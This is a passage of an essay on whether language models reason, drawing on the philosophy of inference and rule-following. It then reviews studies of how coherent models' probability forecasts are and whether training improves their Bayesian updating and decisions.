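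Lawrence and Maasch reject search as a definition. They quote Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, who said in 1983 that the same theorem-proving program can be described as searching or as reasoning. Search describes how the program finds a solution, while reasoning concerns whether the steps in the solution are valid. That seems right, and it explains why each definition misses something, since steps can be valid but chosen at random, or found by a clever search but invalid. Nwadike and colleagues partly make up for this by asking evaluators to check whether the steps are valid.

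Their view can be tested by checking whether a system takes more steps on harder problems and whether later steps depend on earlier ones. Russin and colleagues found that models needed more written reasoning for more distant pairs, which fits this view, although the extra length could be padding. Nwadike and colleagues think a single pass through a network can't carry out an open-ended search, so they look for the steps in what the model writes. That works only if the written steps help produce the answer.

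The same answer can count as reasoning in one model and not in another. A model that has seen three school maths problems may have to work out the fourth, whereas one that has seen 10,000 may solve the next by association. An evaluator therefore needs to know what was in the training data to classify an answer, and AI companies seldom publish that.

### Taking the premises to support the conclusion

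Philosophers have usually asked what reasoning is from the reasoner's point of view. Boghossian (2012), in *What is inference?*, gives a simple example. You recall that it rained last night, and you know that if it rained, the streets are wet, so you conclude that the streets are wet. The first two beliefs cause the third, but beliefs can also cause other beliefs in ways that aren't inference.

Boghossian (2016), in *Reasoning and Reflection*, describes a habitually depressed man who, whenever he thinks "I am having so much fun", goes on to think "But there is so much suffering in the world". The content of the first thought causes the second, but he isn't inferring anything. According to Boghossian, this is because the man doesn't *take* the first thought to support the second. The explanation can't be that the first thought doesn't support the second, because the same is true of the premises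 in bad reasoning, which is still reasoning. Boghossian's Taking Condition says that someone infers a conclusion only if she takes her premises to support it and draws it because of that.

The condition excludes much clever behaviour. A nesting piping plover, a small shorebird, pretends to have a broken wing to lure intruders away from its nest. If the same person walks by every day and does no harm, the bird stops pretending for that person but still does it for strangers. The philosopher Hilary Kornblith counts this as reasoning because the bird combines new information with old. Boghossian replies that a burglar alarm also responds to information, and so does the brain when it deepens our breathing to clear carbon dioxide from the blood. He thinks the plover's built-in rule is only slightly more complicated than a frog's rule of flicking its tongue at anything that looks like a fly, and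 that the extra complication doesn't make the plover a reasoner. A sceptic could say that a language model is also just a complicated mechanism, produced by training instead of evolution.

The Taking Condition seems to lead to an infinite regress, which Lewis Carroll dramatised in 1895 in a dialogue between Achilles and a tortoise. The tortoise accepts the premises of an argument but asks why it must accept the conclusion. Achilles adds a further premise, that if the first premises are true, so is the conclusion. The tortoise accepts that too, and asks the same question. If taking the rain to support the conclusion that the streets are wet is one more belief to reason from, the thinker must also take the enlarged set of beliefs to support that conclusion, and so on for ever.

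Boghossian answers that the taking could be a background condition that lets the thinker draw the conclusion from the premises, rather than another premise. It could also be a tacit belief that guides the thinker as a rule does, without the thinker consulting it. He favours something like the tacit belief, but he admits he can't say much about how tacit guidance works, which is a serious gap if we want to know whether a machine has such guidance.

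Other philosophers have attacked the taking condition itself. Wright (2012) concludes that we should abandon it. Smithies, in *Inference Without the Taking Condition*, argues that it can't account for all the knowledge we ordinarily think we gain by inference. *Against Boghossian, Wright and Broome on inference* (2014) proposes a different test for theories of inference. A good theory, whether or not it mentions taking, should explain why it is absurd to draw a conclusion while judging that the premises don't support it, much as it is absurd to say "It's raining, but I don't believe it".

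In *Inferential Transitions*, Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017) defend a much weaker version of the taking condition. They think a thinker implicitly takes premises to support a conclusion whenever a rule built into the structure of its mind guides the step from one to the other. If a network's learned weights can count as that sort of structure, and its internal states as the right sort of representations, a model could meet the condition without reflecting on anything.

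*An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026) offers some evidence about whether models register that one thing supports another. Researchers had reasoning models judge whether worked solutions were valid. They trained a probe, a simple classifier, on cases the models had judged correctly, to predict from a model's internal activity whether the reasoning was valid. The internal signal was unreliable for solutions that reached the right answer by bad reasoning and that the model had wrongly judged valid. As a model wrote out its assessment, the signal tended to drift from tracking whether the reasoning was valid towards tracking whether the answer was right. People similarly accept bad arguments more readily when they already believe the conclusion.

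This falls short of what Boghossian means by "taking". A probe shows that information is present in the network, but he also requires the thinker to draw the conclusion *because* of it. A better test would be to alter the internal signal and see whether the model's own conclusions change. Another test could use his claim that people can revise their rules. Someone who comes to believe that modus ponens fails in certain cases can resolve to stop using it there, and may succeed. To test a model for a similar ability, we could point out that a set of height comparisons comes from different years of the children's lives. If the model has any control over its use of transitivity, it should stop chaining the comparisons together, and it should not need a reminder on later questions.

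Boghossian compares ordinary reasoning with an ideal in which the thinker knows her premises, takes them to support the conclusion, knows why they do, and infers it for that reason. He thinks everyday human reasoning only approximates this ideal, because full reflection is slow and demanding. Elsewhere he grants that the rain inference doesn't seem to involve an explicit state of taking the premises to support the conclusion, although an adult could form one. If tacit taking is enough for people, it seems unfair to fault a model for lacking the explicit kind.

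### Which rule is a system following?

Lawrence and Maasch's definition and Boghossian's talk of tacit guidance assume that there is a fact about which rule a system follows. Saul Kripke questioned this in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Suppose a woman has never added numbers as large as 57. Asked for 68 + 57, she says 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she has always meant "quus", an operation that gives the same results as addition when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. All her past answers fit both operations. The sceptic asks what makes 125, and not 5, the answer that agrees with what she meant.

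Saying that she was disposed to answer 125 doesn't help, because people are also disposed to make mistakes with long sums, and a rule is supposed to distinguish mistakes from correct answers. Even if she once told herself to "count the two heaps together", the sceptic can reinterpret "count" in the same way.

Boghossian (2012), in *Blind Rule-Following*, separates following a rule from conforming to it. Anything a person does conforms to infinitely many rules, but she doesn't follow them all. She follows a rule when she has accepted it, her acceptance explains what she does, and the rule is her reason for doing it. A calculator has weaker versions of the first two features, since its programming explains its answers, but it doesn't act for reasons. Boghossian is willing to say that it follows the rule for addition in this reduced sense. A neural network might follow a rule in this sense too,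 if a rule it learned in training explains its answers, and experiments can help to show whether one does.

Kripke's problem still makes trained networks harder to describe than calculators. He observed that we decide whether a machine has malfunctioned by asking what its designer intended. The developers of a language model choose the training data and the objective, but nobody writes a rule for addition into the network. If it adds correctly up to twelve digits and fails at thirteen, it may be adding with limited memory, or it may be perfectly following a different rule that matches addition only up to twelve digits. Examining the network's internals helps, because a mechanism that carries digits until it runs out of room is different from a list of memorised sums. Researchers can then choose the simplest rule that predicts what happens when they alter the mechanism. More than one rule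 will still fit the results of any finite set of alterations, as is also true of experiments on people.

Philosophers haven't solved the problem for people either. Crispin Wright proposes that we follow rules by intending to keep to a pattern and acting on that intention. Boghossian grants that this answers Kripke's particular challenge but denies that it can fully explain rule-following, and he thinks other accounts face powerful objections too. He ends up with a paradox in which we both must and can't make sense of someone following a rule. No experiment will persuade a thoroughgoing sceptic, who accepts every fact about the system and still asks why those facts pick out one rule. But this scepticism applies as much to human reasoning as to a network's, so it can't distinguish them.

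### Answering for what one says

On Brandom's view, reasoning is something people do with one another. Asserting a claim commits the speaker to it, so the speaker becomes answerable for it, and others may rely on it or demand reasons. He gives the example of a parrot that says "That's red" whenever it sees something red. Its reports may be as reliable as ours, but it doesn't treat "red" as ruling out "green" or implying "coloured", so it hasn't said anything in the full sense.

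Language models handle implications much better than a parrot does, so doubts about whether they reason have to concern commitment. Someone who says that Ann is taller than Bo, then sees that Bo is half a head taller, has to withdraw the claim or explain the discrepancy. A model can do this within a conversation, but in the next one it may have no record of what it said. It also has no reputation to lose, except through the company that sells it.

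Tests can show how well a model keeps track of what it has said, whether it defends or withdraws claims for good reasons, and whether it later remembers withdrawing them. Poor results would count heavily against the claim that the model reasons, but good results wouldn't settle the question, because for Brandom a commitment depends partly on other people recognising it. For example, a clerk's promise can bind a bank because the law and the bank's customers treat the promise as the bank's. Whether anyone should treat a model as answerable in its own right is a decision about social practice that experiments can only inform.

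### Retrieval, regularity or reasoning

Critics and defenders of language models draw on these ideas, often without saying which. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, told Quanta Magazine that reasoning models do "approximate retrieval", something between pattern matching and reasoning but closer to pattern matching. On this hypothesis, a model learns examples of what reasoning looks like during training and combines pieces of them. The text it writes before answering would work like the mumbling of someone trying to jog her memory. The words could make the right continuation more likely even if they didn't describe a line of thought. This would fit experiments in which models still did well after researchers replaced their chains of thought with irrelevant ones.

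Approximate retrieval differs from Block's machine because it can produce text that nobody has written before. Without that ability, it couldn't explain how OpenAI's model solved the unit distance problem, an achievement Kambhampati accepts, since no document contained the solution beforehand. But the more that retrieval can explain, the less it differs from reasoning. Suppose a model has absorbed many arguments of the form "A is taller than B, B is taller than C, so A is taller than C". Given the same kind of premises about Ann, Bo and Cy, it retrieves the pattern and puts in the names. This could equally be described as applying a rule. To distinguish retrieval from reasoning, the hypothesis must limit how abstract the retrieved pattern can be.

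Kambhampati proposes a testable limit called the "inference horizon", the number of steps that a model's training has equipped it to follow. He expects models to do well up to the horizon and badly beyond it, because in most cases they probably haven't learned the underlying procedure. Newer models seem to have longer horizons. If a model reliably carried out a procedure at lengths far beyond its training, with no other software checking its work, that would be strong evidence against his view. Evidence that the network had learned the procedure itself would be even stronger.

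Højer (2025) goes further in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason* and prefers to call what language models do "inference", in the statistical sense of going from data to a prediction. He describes a language model as a Markov process, meaning that its next state depends only on its present state, which is the text in a context window with a fixed maximum length. On this view, apparent logic is a regularity in next-token probabilities that the model learned from its training data, and nothing in training guarantees that the regularity will hold.

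He also defines two measures of how regular a model is, both of which would be zero for a perfect reasoner. The first, ε, bounds how much the model's output probabilities change when someone rewrites a problem without changing its logic. If a model gives "Cy" 95 percent and "Bo" 5 percent, and reordering the premises changes these to 90 and 10, then ε must be at least 0.05. The second, δ, bounds how far the probability of the conclusion that a rule requires falls short of 1. If the rule requires "Cy" in this example, then δ must be at least 0.10.

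Højer relies too heavily on the Markov description. Any computer with a finite memory is a Markov process, because what it does next depends only on the present contents of its memory and any new input. That includes a computer running a proof assistant, which applies logical rules strictly. His point about training is better, but the lack of a guarantee doesn't show that a model has failed to learn a rule. He also grants that nobody knows whether models can enforce logical structure in principle.

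He also treats the evidence unevenly. He cites models' inconsistencies as a sign that they don't reason, yet he says that good scores on his measures would show only that the model is stable. If inconsistency counts against reasoning, good scores should count at least a little in its favour. So no test of a model's answers could change his verdict. He does plan to train small networks on data with a known logical structure and study what they learn. A clear finding that one had learned the rule behind its data ought to matter to him.

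Kempt and Lavie (2026), in *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!*, take almost the opposite view. They define reasoning as the ability to solve problems or produce new information through one's own intellectual capacity, and they hold that it can be purely behavioural. On this view, a model that imitates someone thinking out loud, tests the result, notices a mistake and corrects it is reasoning, even if it doesn't understand what it is doing. People also learn to reason by copying others, and they often use methods whose principles they couldn't explain. But Kempt and Lavie write that models, unlike people, lack common sense and a grounding in the world, so their reasoning is brittle and one wrong step can spoil everything after it.

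A simulation can sometimes be the real thing. Simulating addition gives a real sum, although simulating a storm produces no rain. Reasoning seems closer to addition, provided that the simulation reproduces the steps and not just their appearance. Block's machine could also appear to notice and correct a mistake, because its programmers would have written conversations in which that happens. Kempt and Lavie could answer that the machine doesn't use its *own* intellectual capacity. But then behaviour alone doesn't separate reasoning from imitation, and we need to know what makes a capacity the system's own.

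Kempt and Lavie would presumably change their minds if models turned out to be unable to correct themselves or produce anything new. Discoveries about models' internal computation would matter much less to them, since they already accept that models may work quite differently from people.

### Would real reasoning make a difference?

Functionalists in the philosophy of mind define beliefs and inferences by their role, meaning what causes them and what they cause. This suggests a challenge to anyone who says that a model only imitates reasoning. Unless real reasoning differs from the imitation in some observable way, the word "real" adds nothing.

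Block's machine doesn't answer this challenge, because functionalists can count what happens inside a system as well as what comes out. The machine and a reasoner might give identical replies in conversation, but damage would affect them differently. If someone deleted one stored conversation, the machine might lose its reply to one version of the height puzzle and still solve the rest. Damage to a reasoner's mechanism for transitivity would affect every puzzle that depends on it. A functionalist can therefore agree with Block that behaviour isn't enough and still maintain that experiments can test for the difference.

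The challenge does not affect part of Boghossian's view. *What is inference?* covers only reasoning that is conscious and voluntary. If consciousness is essential to reasoning, a record of a model's answers or computations cannot show that the model reasons unless we also have a theory of which computations are conscious. People who disagree about that theory could accept all the same experimental results and still disagree about whether the model reasons.

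Boghossian also considers whether the dispute is only about a word, since we could coin "schmeasoning" to cover both human reasoning and the plover's built-in transitions. He replies that we would still have to treat the two differently, because we praise and blame people for how they reason and can't sensibly blame a plover. That difference is real, but it concerns what we may fairly demand of the reasoner. If a model misreads a scan because it relied on a shortcut, an engineer may be able to find the shortcut and remove it. But the engineer can't determine from the network whether the model, its developer or the doctor who trusted it is to blame.

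## How coherent are models, and does more coherence help?

We can test whether a model's credences are coherent without settling what reasoning is. For example, a tester can ask a model how likely it is to rain tomorrow, ask in a separate conversation how likely it is to stay dry, and check whether the two answers add up to 100%. Models fail tests like this to very different degrees, and people fail them too. So we need to know how incoherent a model is, and whether making it more coherent would improve its beliefs.

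### Approximating an ideal nobody can reach

No finite reasoner can be fully coherent, because that would require being certain of every logical truth, however hard it is to prove. Even everyday opinions are hard to keep coherent. If someone has views about who will win the next election, by how much, and what the economy will do in the meantime, those views are probably incoherent somewhere, and she may be unable to fix every conflict even after she notices the problem.

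In 1996, the philosopher Lyle Zynda compared trying to be coherent to machining a cylindrical part. No lathe cuts a perfect cylinder, but some parts come closer to the specification than others, and the factory has a reason to buy a better lathe. The comparison works only if being nearly coherent is useful, as being nearly round is for a part that has to fit into a machine.

The usual arguments for coherence appeal to betting or accuracy. Suppose a forecaster has a credence of 0.7 in rain and 0.5 in no rain, and treats each credence as a fair price for a ticket that pays 1 if the claim is true. She will pay 1.2 for both tickets, and exactly one will pay out, so she loses 0.2 whatever the weather. Philosophers call a set of bets with a guaranteed loss a Dutch book.

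Her credences are also less accurate than they could be. A common way to measure inaccuracy is to count a true claim as 1 and a false one as 0, square the difference between each credence and that value, and add the squares. If it rains, her total error is 0.3² + 0.5² = 0.34. The table compares her credences with three alternatives.

| Credence in rain | Credence in no rain | Certain betting loss | Error if it rains | Error if it stays dry |
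|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.1 | 0.325 | 0.725 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.32 | 0.72 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The nearest coherent pair is 0.6 and 0.4, which beats the original in both kinds of weather. Moving halfway, to 0.65 and 0.45, also helps by every measure. Glauber De Bona and Julia Staffel proved in 2018 that incoherent thinkers can always move towards coherence in a way that brings both benefits at once. Staffel's book *Unsettled Thoughts* (2019) uses results like this to argue that people who can't be coherent should still try to come close.

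But the pair 0.5 and 0.5 is also coherent, and if it rains, its error is 0.50 instead of 0.34. The guarantee covers only repairs in the right direction, so knowing that a forecaster has become more coherent isn't enough to conclude that her forecasts have improved.

The guaranteed gain may also be small. Here it is 0.02, the squared distance between the original pair and the nearest coherent one (0.1² + 0.1²). More generally, for a wide class of accuracy measures, the largest gain in accuracy that the thinker could be guaranteed equals the distance to the nearest coherent credences, using the distance measure that corresponds to the accuracy measure.

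Incoherence can be measured in several ways. Staffel (2015), in *Measuring the overall incoherence of credence functions*, compares betting losses, distances and a method that looks for coherent subsets of the credences, and favours one betting measure and a distance that corresponds to it. A betting measure has to limit the total stake, because otherwise anyone could double the loss by doubling the bets. *Degrees of incoherence, Dutch bookability & guidance value* (2022) argues that the size of a guaranteed loss is a poor measure of how well credences guide decisions. It replaces betting losses with scores like the squared error above, and shows that if the scores for accuracy and practical value are similar enough, some small move towards coherence improves both.

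When a thinker learns that E is true, the standard rule sets her new credence in rain by dividing her old credence in "E and rain" by her old credence in E. De Bona and Staffel (2021) point out in *Updating Incoherent Credences* that this rule isn't defined for incoherent starting credences. She could still do the division, but Babic (2020) argues in *Approximate Coherentism and Luck* that it can leave her more or less coherent depending on what she happens to observe. Suppose she has a credence of 0.1 that the barometer will fall, 0.06 that it will fall and it will rain, and 0.05 that it will fall and stay dry. The last two should add up to 0.1, but they add up to 0.11. If the barometer falls, division turns them into 0.6 for rain and 0.5 for no rain, which add up to 1.1 instead of 1, so the excess grows from 0.01 to 0.1. If it doesn't fall, the flaw doesn't affect her new credences, so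 her rationality depends on the barometer, which seems odd.

### When coherence costs accuracy

In 1956, the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster published their theory of the second best, which shows that if one condition for the best outcome can't be met, it may no longer be best to meet the others. They were writing about markets, but the same problem can arise when we try to approximate ideal credences.

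Suppose it rains on 70 percent of days like tomorrow, so the forecaster's credence of 0.7 in rain is right, but she can't change her credence of 0.5 in no rain. She can become coherent only by lowering her credence in rain to 0.5. That would raise her expected error from 0.46 to 0.50, so she should stay incoherent. A developer who can improve a model's answers to some questions but not to others may be in the same position.

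Incoherence can also be a side effect of a good method. *The accuracy-coherence tradeoff in cognition* gives the example of someone choosing a car. If she always picked the cheapest and considered safety only when prices were equal, her choices would be consistent but foolish. A better method is to choose the safer car when prices differ by less than $1,000, and the cheaper one otherwise. Suppose car A costs $19,000 and has four stars for safety, B costs $18,600 and has two and a half, and C costs $17,800 and has one. She prefers A to B and B to C because they are safer and cost only slightly more. But she prefers C to A because A costs $1,200 more, so her preferences form a circle.

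The same thing happens with judgements of fact. One quick way to judge which of two cities is larger is to go through clues in order of reliability, such as whether each city has an airport, and stop at the first clue that separates them. This never produces a circular ranking, but a single misleading clue can make the answer wrong. Waiting until one city leads by two clues should be more accurate, but for some sets of three cities the judgements form a circle, with each city judged larger than the next and the last judged larger than the first.

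The essay also argues that limited thinkers do best with several methods suited to different problems, and that each extra method adds another chance for answers to conflict. This could well apply to language models. Most of the models that Russin and colleagues tested seemed to use one method for familiar orderings and another for new premises, and the two methods won't necessarily agree.

These examples don't refute De Bona and Staffel, because there is still a way to improve any incoherent set of judgements. But noticing the circle and working out how to repair it takes time. The trade-off is therefore sharper for a thinker who must answer quickly than for a model that can use thousands of words to check its answers against one another.

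### Ideals for reasoners with limits

Another response is to pick an ideal that a limited reasoner could actually meet. In 1995, the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian proposed one called bounded optimality, which applies to programs instead of beliefs or actions. A program is bounded-optimal for a machine if no other program that the machine can run would do better on average:

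V(best program, M, E, U) ≥ V(l, M, E, U) for every program l that M can run

M is the machine, E is the range of situations it will face, U scores the results, and V is the expected score. The score accounts for time limits, because a program that finds the perfect answer too late scores badly. Since the best program is usually too hard to find, Russell and Subramanian also defined a looser standard. A program meets it if, on hard enough problems, it would match the best program if it ran on a machine faster by some fixed factor.

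Bounded optimality is a sensible target for engineers, but a bounded-optimal program need not have rational structure. If height puzzles always listed people from tallest to shortest, a program that named the last person mentioned would be the best possible for its machine at finding the shortest, even though it never compared anyone's height.

Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016, stays closer to coherence. It deals with claims such as "this digit of π is a 7", where nobody has calculated the digit. A credence of 0.1 seems right. But the claim is either provable or refutable, so a reasoner who saw every mathematical consequence of what she knew would have a credence of 0 or 1.

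Garrabrant and colleagues imagine a market in mathematical claims. Each day the reasoner sets prices, a slow theorem prover settles a few more claims, and traders buy and sell contracts that pay 1 if a claim is true. The traders are programs that must run reasonably fast, and the reasoner meets the standard if none of them can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. A price of 0.1 for each far-off digit is safe if no fast program can find a pattern in the digits, but at 0.3 a trader could keep selling contracts and come out ahead.

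They proved that an algorithm can meet this standard and that its prices become fully coherent in the limit. If a fast program can list a series of theorems, their prices also approach 1, possibly long before the proofs are found. The algorithm is much too slow to use, and coherence in the limit guarantees little about the prices on any particular day. But the standard is reasonable. A reasoner can meet it while missing consequences that are hard to find, but not while repeating a mistake that a simple program could exploit, such as always pricing rain and no rain at a total of 1.2.

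### Do models' forecasts fit together?

In early experiments, researchers had to build coherence into small models. In *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning*, Betz and Richardson (2023) pretrained networks on synthetic text and found them globally inconsistent. Training the networks further on text they had generated gradually made their degrees of belief more coherent.

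In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) took real forecasting questions from prediction sites and news articles. They had a language model write logically related versions, asked for a forecast on each version separately, and applied ten checks to the forecasts. For example, forecasts for a claim and its negation should add up to 1, and a reworded question should get the same forecast. The forecast for "P and Q" shouldn't exceed the forecast for either part, or fall below the sum of those two forecasts minus 1. The forecast for P, multiplied by the forecast for Q if P happens, should equal the forecast for "P and Q".

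A set of forecasts failed a check if it was at least about as incoherent as giving probabilities of 0.5 to a claim and 0.6 to its negation. On questions from prediction sites, OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models of its time, failed 58 percent of negation checks, 56 percent of rewording checks and 24 percent of conjunction checks. The conjunction check is easier to pass by luck because it allows a range of answers, so the lower failure rate doesn't show that the model was better with "and".

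Newer models are more coherent, but not uniformly. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) tested 15 models, including versions of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. They showed each model 60 days of a stock's returns and asked in separate sessions for the probability of 14 events the next day. The events were built from four ranges of returns, so their logical relations were known. One model gave 0.4000 to a small fall, 0.3833 to a small rise and 0.8167 to one or the other, when the last figure should have been 0.7833, the sum of the first two.

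Their measure of incoherence is the largest profit that someone betting against the model could guarantee for each unit staked:

incoherence = max over bets b of [ min over outcomes ω of Σ bᵢ(ωᵢ − pᵢ) ], with Σ|bᵢ| ≤ 1

Here pᵢ is the model's probability for event i, bᵢ is the stake on it (negative for a bet against), and ωᵢ is 1 if the event happens in outcome ω and 0 if it doesn't. For the forecaster with credences of 0.7 and 0.5, the best strategy is to stake half a unit against each claim, which earns 0.35 + 0.25 − 0.5 = 0.1. The measure is also the smallest amount d such that changing each probability by at most d can make the whole set coherent.

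On this measure, the fifteen models ranged from about 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model OpenAI released in August 2025, to 0.2 for Mistral Small 3.2. Surprisingly, an older open model did better than every newer Claude and GPT model in the test. But each model ran at its provider's default reasoning setting, so the ranking may partly reflect how much each one reasoned before answering.

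Even the best model, GPT-OSS-120B, was easy to disturb. Andrews and Sarkar gave it short notes that should not have affected its forecasts, or at least their coherence. Most of the notes made it less coherent, including one in which the user mentioned having had coffee, and some increased incoherence about tenfold. One of the most harmful was a remark from a self-confessed novice that "my gut says the probability is around 70%". A forecaster that drifts towards 70 percent on both a question and its opposite becomes incoherent, because the two probabilities should add up to 100 percent.

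More demanding sets of questions also produced more incoherence. This is partly automatic, because extra events give the bettor more bets to choose from. So Andrews and Sarkar compared sets of equal size that differed in how closely their questions were logically connected. The more closely connected sets were still more incoherent, by 0.001 when they linked two stocks and 0.002 when they linked two days.

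Random variation explains little of this incoherence, since 95 percent of GPT-OSS-120B's answers were identical across five attempts. The incoherence almost disappeared when Andrews and Sarkar put all 14 events into one question. The model could make its probabilities consistent when asked for them together, but it didn't work out the related probabilities when someone asked for only one, as chatbot users mostly do.

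### Are accurate forecasters coherent?

Coherence doesn't require accuracy. A forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150 percent tomorrow is coherent, and one who answers 50 percent to every question passes the checks for negation and rewording.

Accuracy requires a little coherence, but not much. A forecaster with no errors gives a probability of 1 to every truth and 0 to every falsehood, which is coherent. Forecasts of uncertain events are never that accurate, so they can be far from coherent. Suppose a forecaster gives 1 to a claim that turns out to be true and 0.63 to its negation, when the two should sum to 1. The average squared error is about 0.2, roughly what the fifteen models scored on stock returns.

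In practice, coherence and accuracy seem to go together. The models that Andrews and Sarkar found more coherent were generally also more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91, although accuracy varied far less than coherence. Paleka and colleagues also found a positive correlation overall, but it depended heavily on which coherence rule they checked. Failures on conditional forecasts had a correlation of 0.92 with forecasting error on questions from prediction sites. Failures on negation had a correlation of 0.60 with error on those questions and −0.36 on questions from news articles, where the forecasters who broke the rule more tended to be slightly more accurate.

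Correlations like these don't show that coherence causes accuracy, because more capable models may be better at both. In the stock test, most of the models may also have learned about the test period during training, and a model that remembered the actual returns would look accurate and coherent without forecasting anything.

A better test is to make a forecaster more coherent and see whether it improves. Paleka and colleagues built a system that asked GPT-4o-mini several related questions, then replaced its answers with the coherent forecasts that would earn a bettor the most against them. This made the forecasts more consistent on the checks the system was designed for, but it didn't reliably improve their consistency on other checks or their accuracy.

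This is consistent with the theorem that the right repair always helps, because the theorem is about the total error across all the related claims. Suppose the forecaster moves from 0.7 for "rain" and 0.5 for "no rain" to 0.6 and 0.4, and it rains. Her error on "no rain" falls from 0.25 to 0.16, while her error on "rain" rises from 0.09 to 0.16. The total falls slightly, from 0.34 to 0.32, but the forecast for "rain", which is the one most people would ask for, gets worse. As with Ali's beliefs about Superman, only the evidence can show which of two clashing credences should change.

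In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines. No AI had won it before (AFP, *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, October 2026; Hindustan Times, *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, September 2026). Metaculus also compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. On questions from May to August 2026, the professionals led by 0.26 points per question, which Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026) treats as a statistical tie. In spring 2025, they had led by about 20 points.

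These contests reward accuracy, so they don't show whether the winning systems would give consistent answers to a question and its negation. The correlations suggest that the winners are probably more coherent than weaker forecasters. But the correlations are too weak, and coherence too sensitive to wording, to assume this without testing. Incoherence may not matter to a user who wants one forecast, but it should matter to someone who combines many into a plan, because the plan may depend on forecasts that can't all be right.

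### Do models learn from evidence as they should?

The probabilistic ideal requires credences to be coherent at each moment and to change correctly when evidence arrives. Bayes' rule multiplies the old credence in each hypothesis by how probable that hypothesis made the evidence, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

*Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a simulated travel agent. In each of five rounds, a model recommended one of three flights and then learned which one the user preferred. The user had fixed preferences about departure time, duration, stops and price, with 624 possible combinations. The user always chose the flight that best suited those preferences, so every choice ruled out some combinations. Under Bayes' rule, all the credence was then shared among the rest.

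A program that applied the rule exactly chose the right flight on new sets of options 58 percent of the time after one round and 81 percent after five. Random guessing would get 33 percent. The best language model reached 58 percent after five rounds, and most models hardly improved after the first round. People who played the travel agent reached 47 percent, so their shortfall was fairly similar to the models'. All of these models are now old, and Qiu and colleagues left open how reasoning models would do.

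They then trained three smaller models in two ways. One used the user's actual choices as the correct answers. The other, which they call Bayesian teaching, used the exact program's recommendations, including its mistakes. Gemma 2 9B, a small open model from Google, went from 37 percent to 61 percent after training on the user's choices and to 76 percent after Bayesian teaching.

The program's recommendations teach a model better than the right answers do, even though some of them are wrong, because they depend only on what the user has shown so far. Imitating them gives the model practice in inferring as much as the evidence supports and no more. After one round, nobody could know which flight the user would want next, so a model trained on the right answer has to imitate answers that depend on information it doesn't have.

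The training carried over to other tasks. Gemma's accuracy rose from 37 to 66 percent on hotel recommendations, which the models had not practised, and from 54 to 73 percent on shopping for real products. These gains count against the argument in an early online essay, *We Shouldn’t Expect AI to Ever be Fully Rational*, that a model's rationality is brittle because the model only emulates rationality it has seen elsewhere. Gemma learned by imitating a program, and what it learned worked on products that the program had never handled. The effect of irrelevant notes on stock forecasts fits the essay's argument much better.

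With real people as users, the trained models even outperformed the exact program. The program's calculations were correct, but they relied on the false assumption that users always choose according to their preferences. The trained models handled the noise in people's choices better.

A model could still make the right recommendations without Bayesian updating. The order of interchangeable examples shouldn't affect predictions, but language models' predictions often depend on the order of the examples they see, as the review *Everything Is Prediction* notes. In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) found that shuffling the rounds made no significant difference for the trained versions of Gemma. The version trained with Bayesian teaching agreed with the exact program 84 percent of the time, compared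 with 69 percent for the version trained on correct answers.

Mistakes by the version with Bayesian teaching were also more reasonable. When it was wrong, it gave the program's second choice an average probability of 52 percent and the program's last choice 17 percent, compared with 48 and 26 percent for the other version. The researchers also read beliefs off the networks' activations. Feeding these beliefs into the exact formula would have raised agreement by only 2 points for the version with Bayesian teaching but by 9 points for the other, which apparently wasn't using some of the information in its activations.

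### Good beliefs and good decisions

In *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) separate errors in a model's credences from errors in how it acts on them. Either kind can occur without the other. They ask a model for a probability and, in a separate conversation, for a decision with stated losses. Then they calculate how much of the expected loss comes from the stated belief and how much from a decision that doesn't match it.

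Suppose that treating a healthy patient costs 7 and failing to treat a sick one costs 3. Treatment is then worthwhile only if the probability of illness is above 0.7. The evidence supports 0.8, but a model estimates 0.6 and recommends treatment anyway. Acting on that estimate would mean not treating, which has an expected cost of 0.8 × 3 = 2.4, while treating has an expected cost of 0.2 × 7 = 1.4. The mistaken belief therefore contributes a loss of 1.0, and the decision's mismatch with that belief contributes −1.0. The total is zero, so scoring only the decision would miss both errors.

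In the researchers' main test, models saw a table of past cases with up to five yes-or-no features and judged a new case. With no features or one, GPT-5.5 made no errors at medium reasoning, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro made none at high reasoning. With five features, Sonnet and Gemini made errors that came mainly from their stated probabilities. The test itself may account for some of these errors, because the correct answer assumed that only the number of active features mattered, which the instructions didn't mention. The models' errors shrank when the researchers scored them against a different reading of the same table.

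Without reasoning, GPT-5.5 often made decisions that didn't match its stated probabilities, even in the simplest cases. When Sun and colleagues gave it the probabilities and asked only for the decision, it still chose the wrong action more than 10 percent of the time. With medium reasoning, it reliably chose the right one.

Sun and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, with rewards for accurate probabilities, for good decisions, or for both. Rewarding accurate probabilities improved the probabilities, but the model's decisions improved much less when it made them in a separate conversation. Rewarding good decisions improved the decisions but left the stated probabilities almost as wrong as before. The researchers suspect the model learned a shortcut from evidence to action without forming a belief it could report. Rewarding both on separate examples improved both, and the gains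 held whether or not the model could see its own stated probability when it decided.

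## How can one test whether a network carries out a given line of reasoning?

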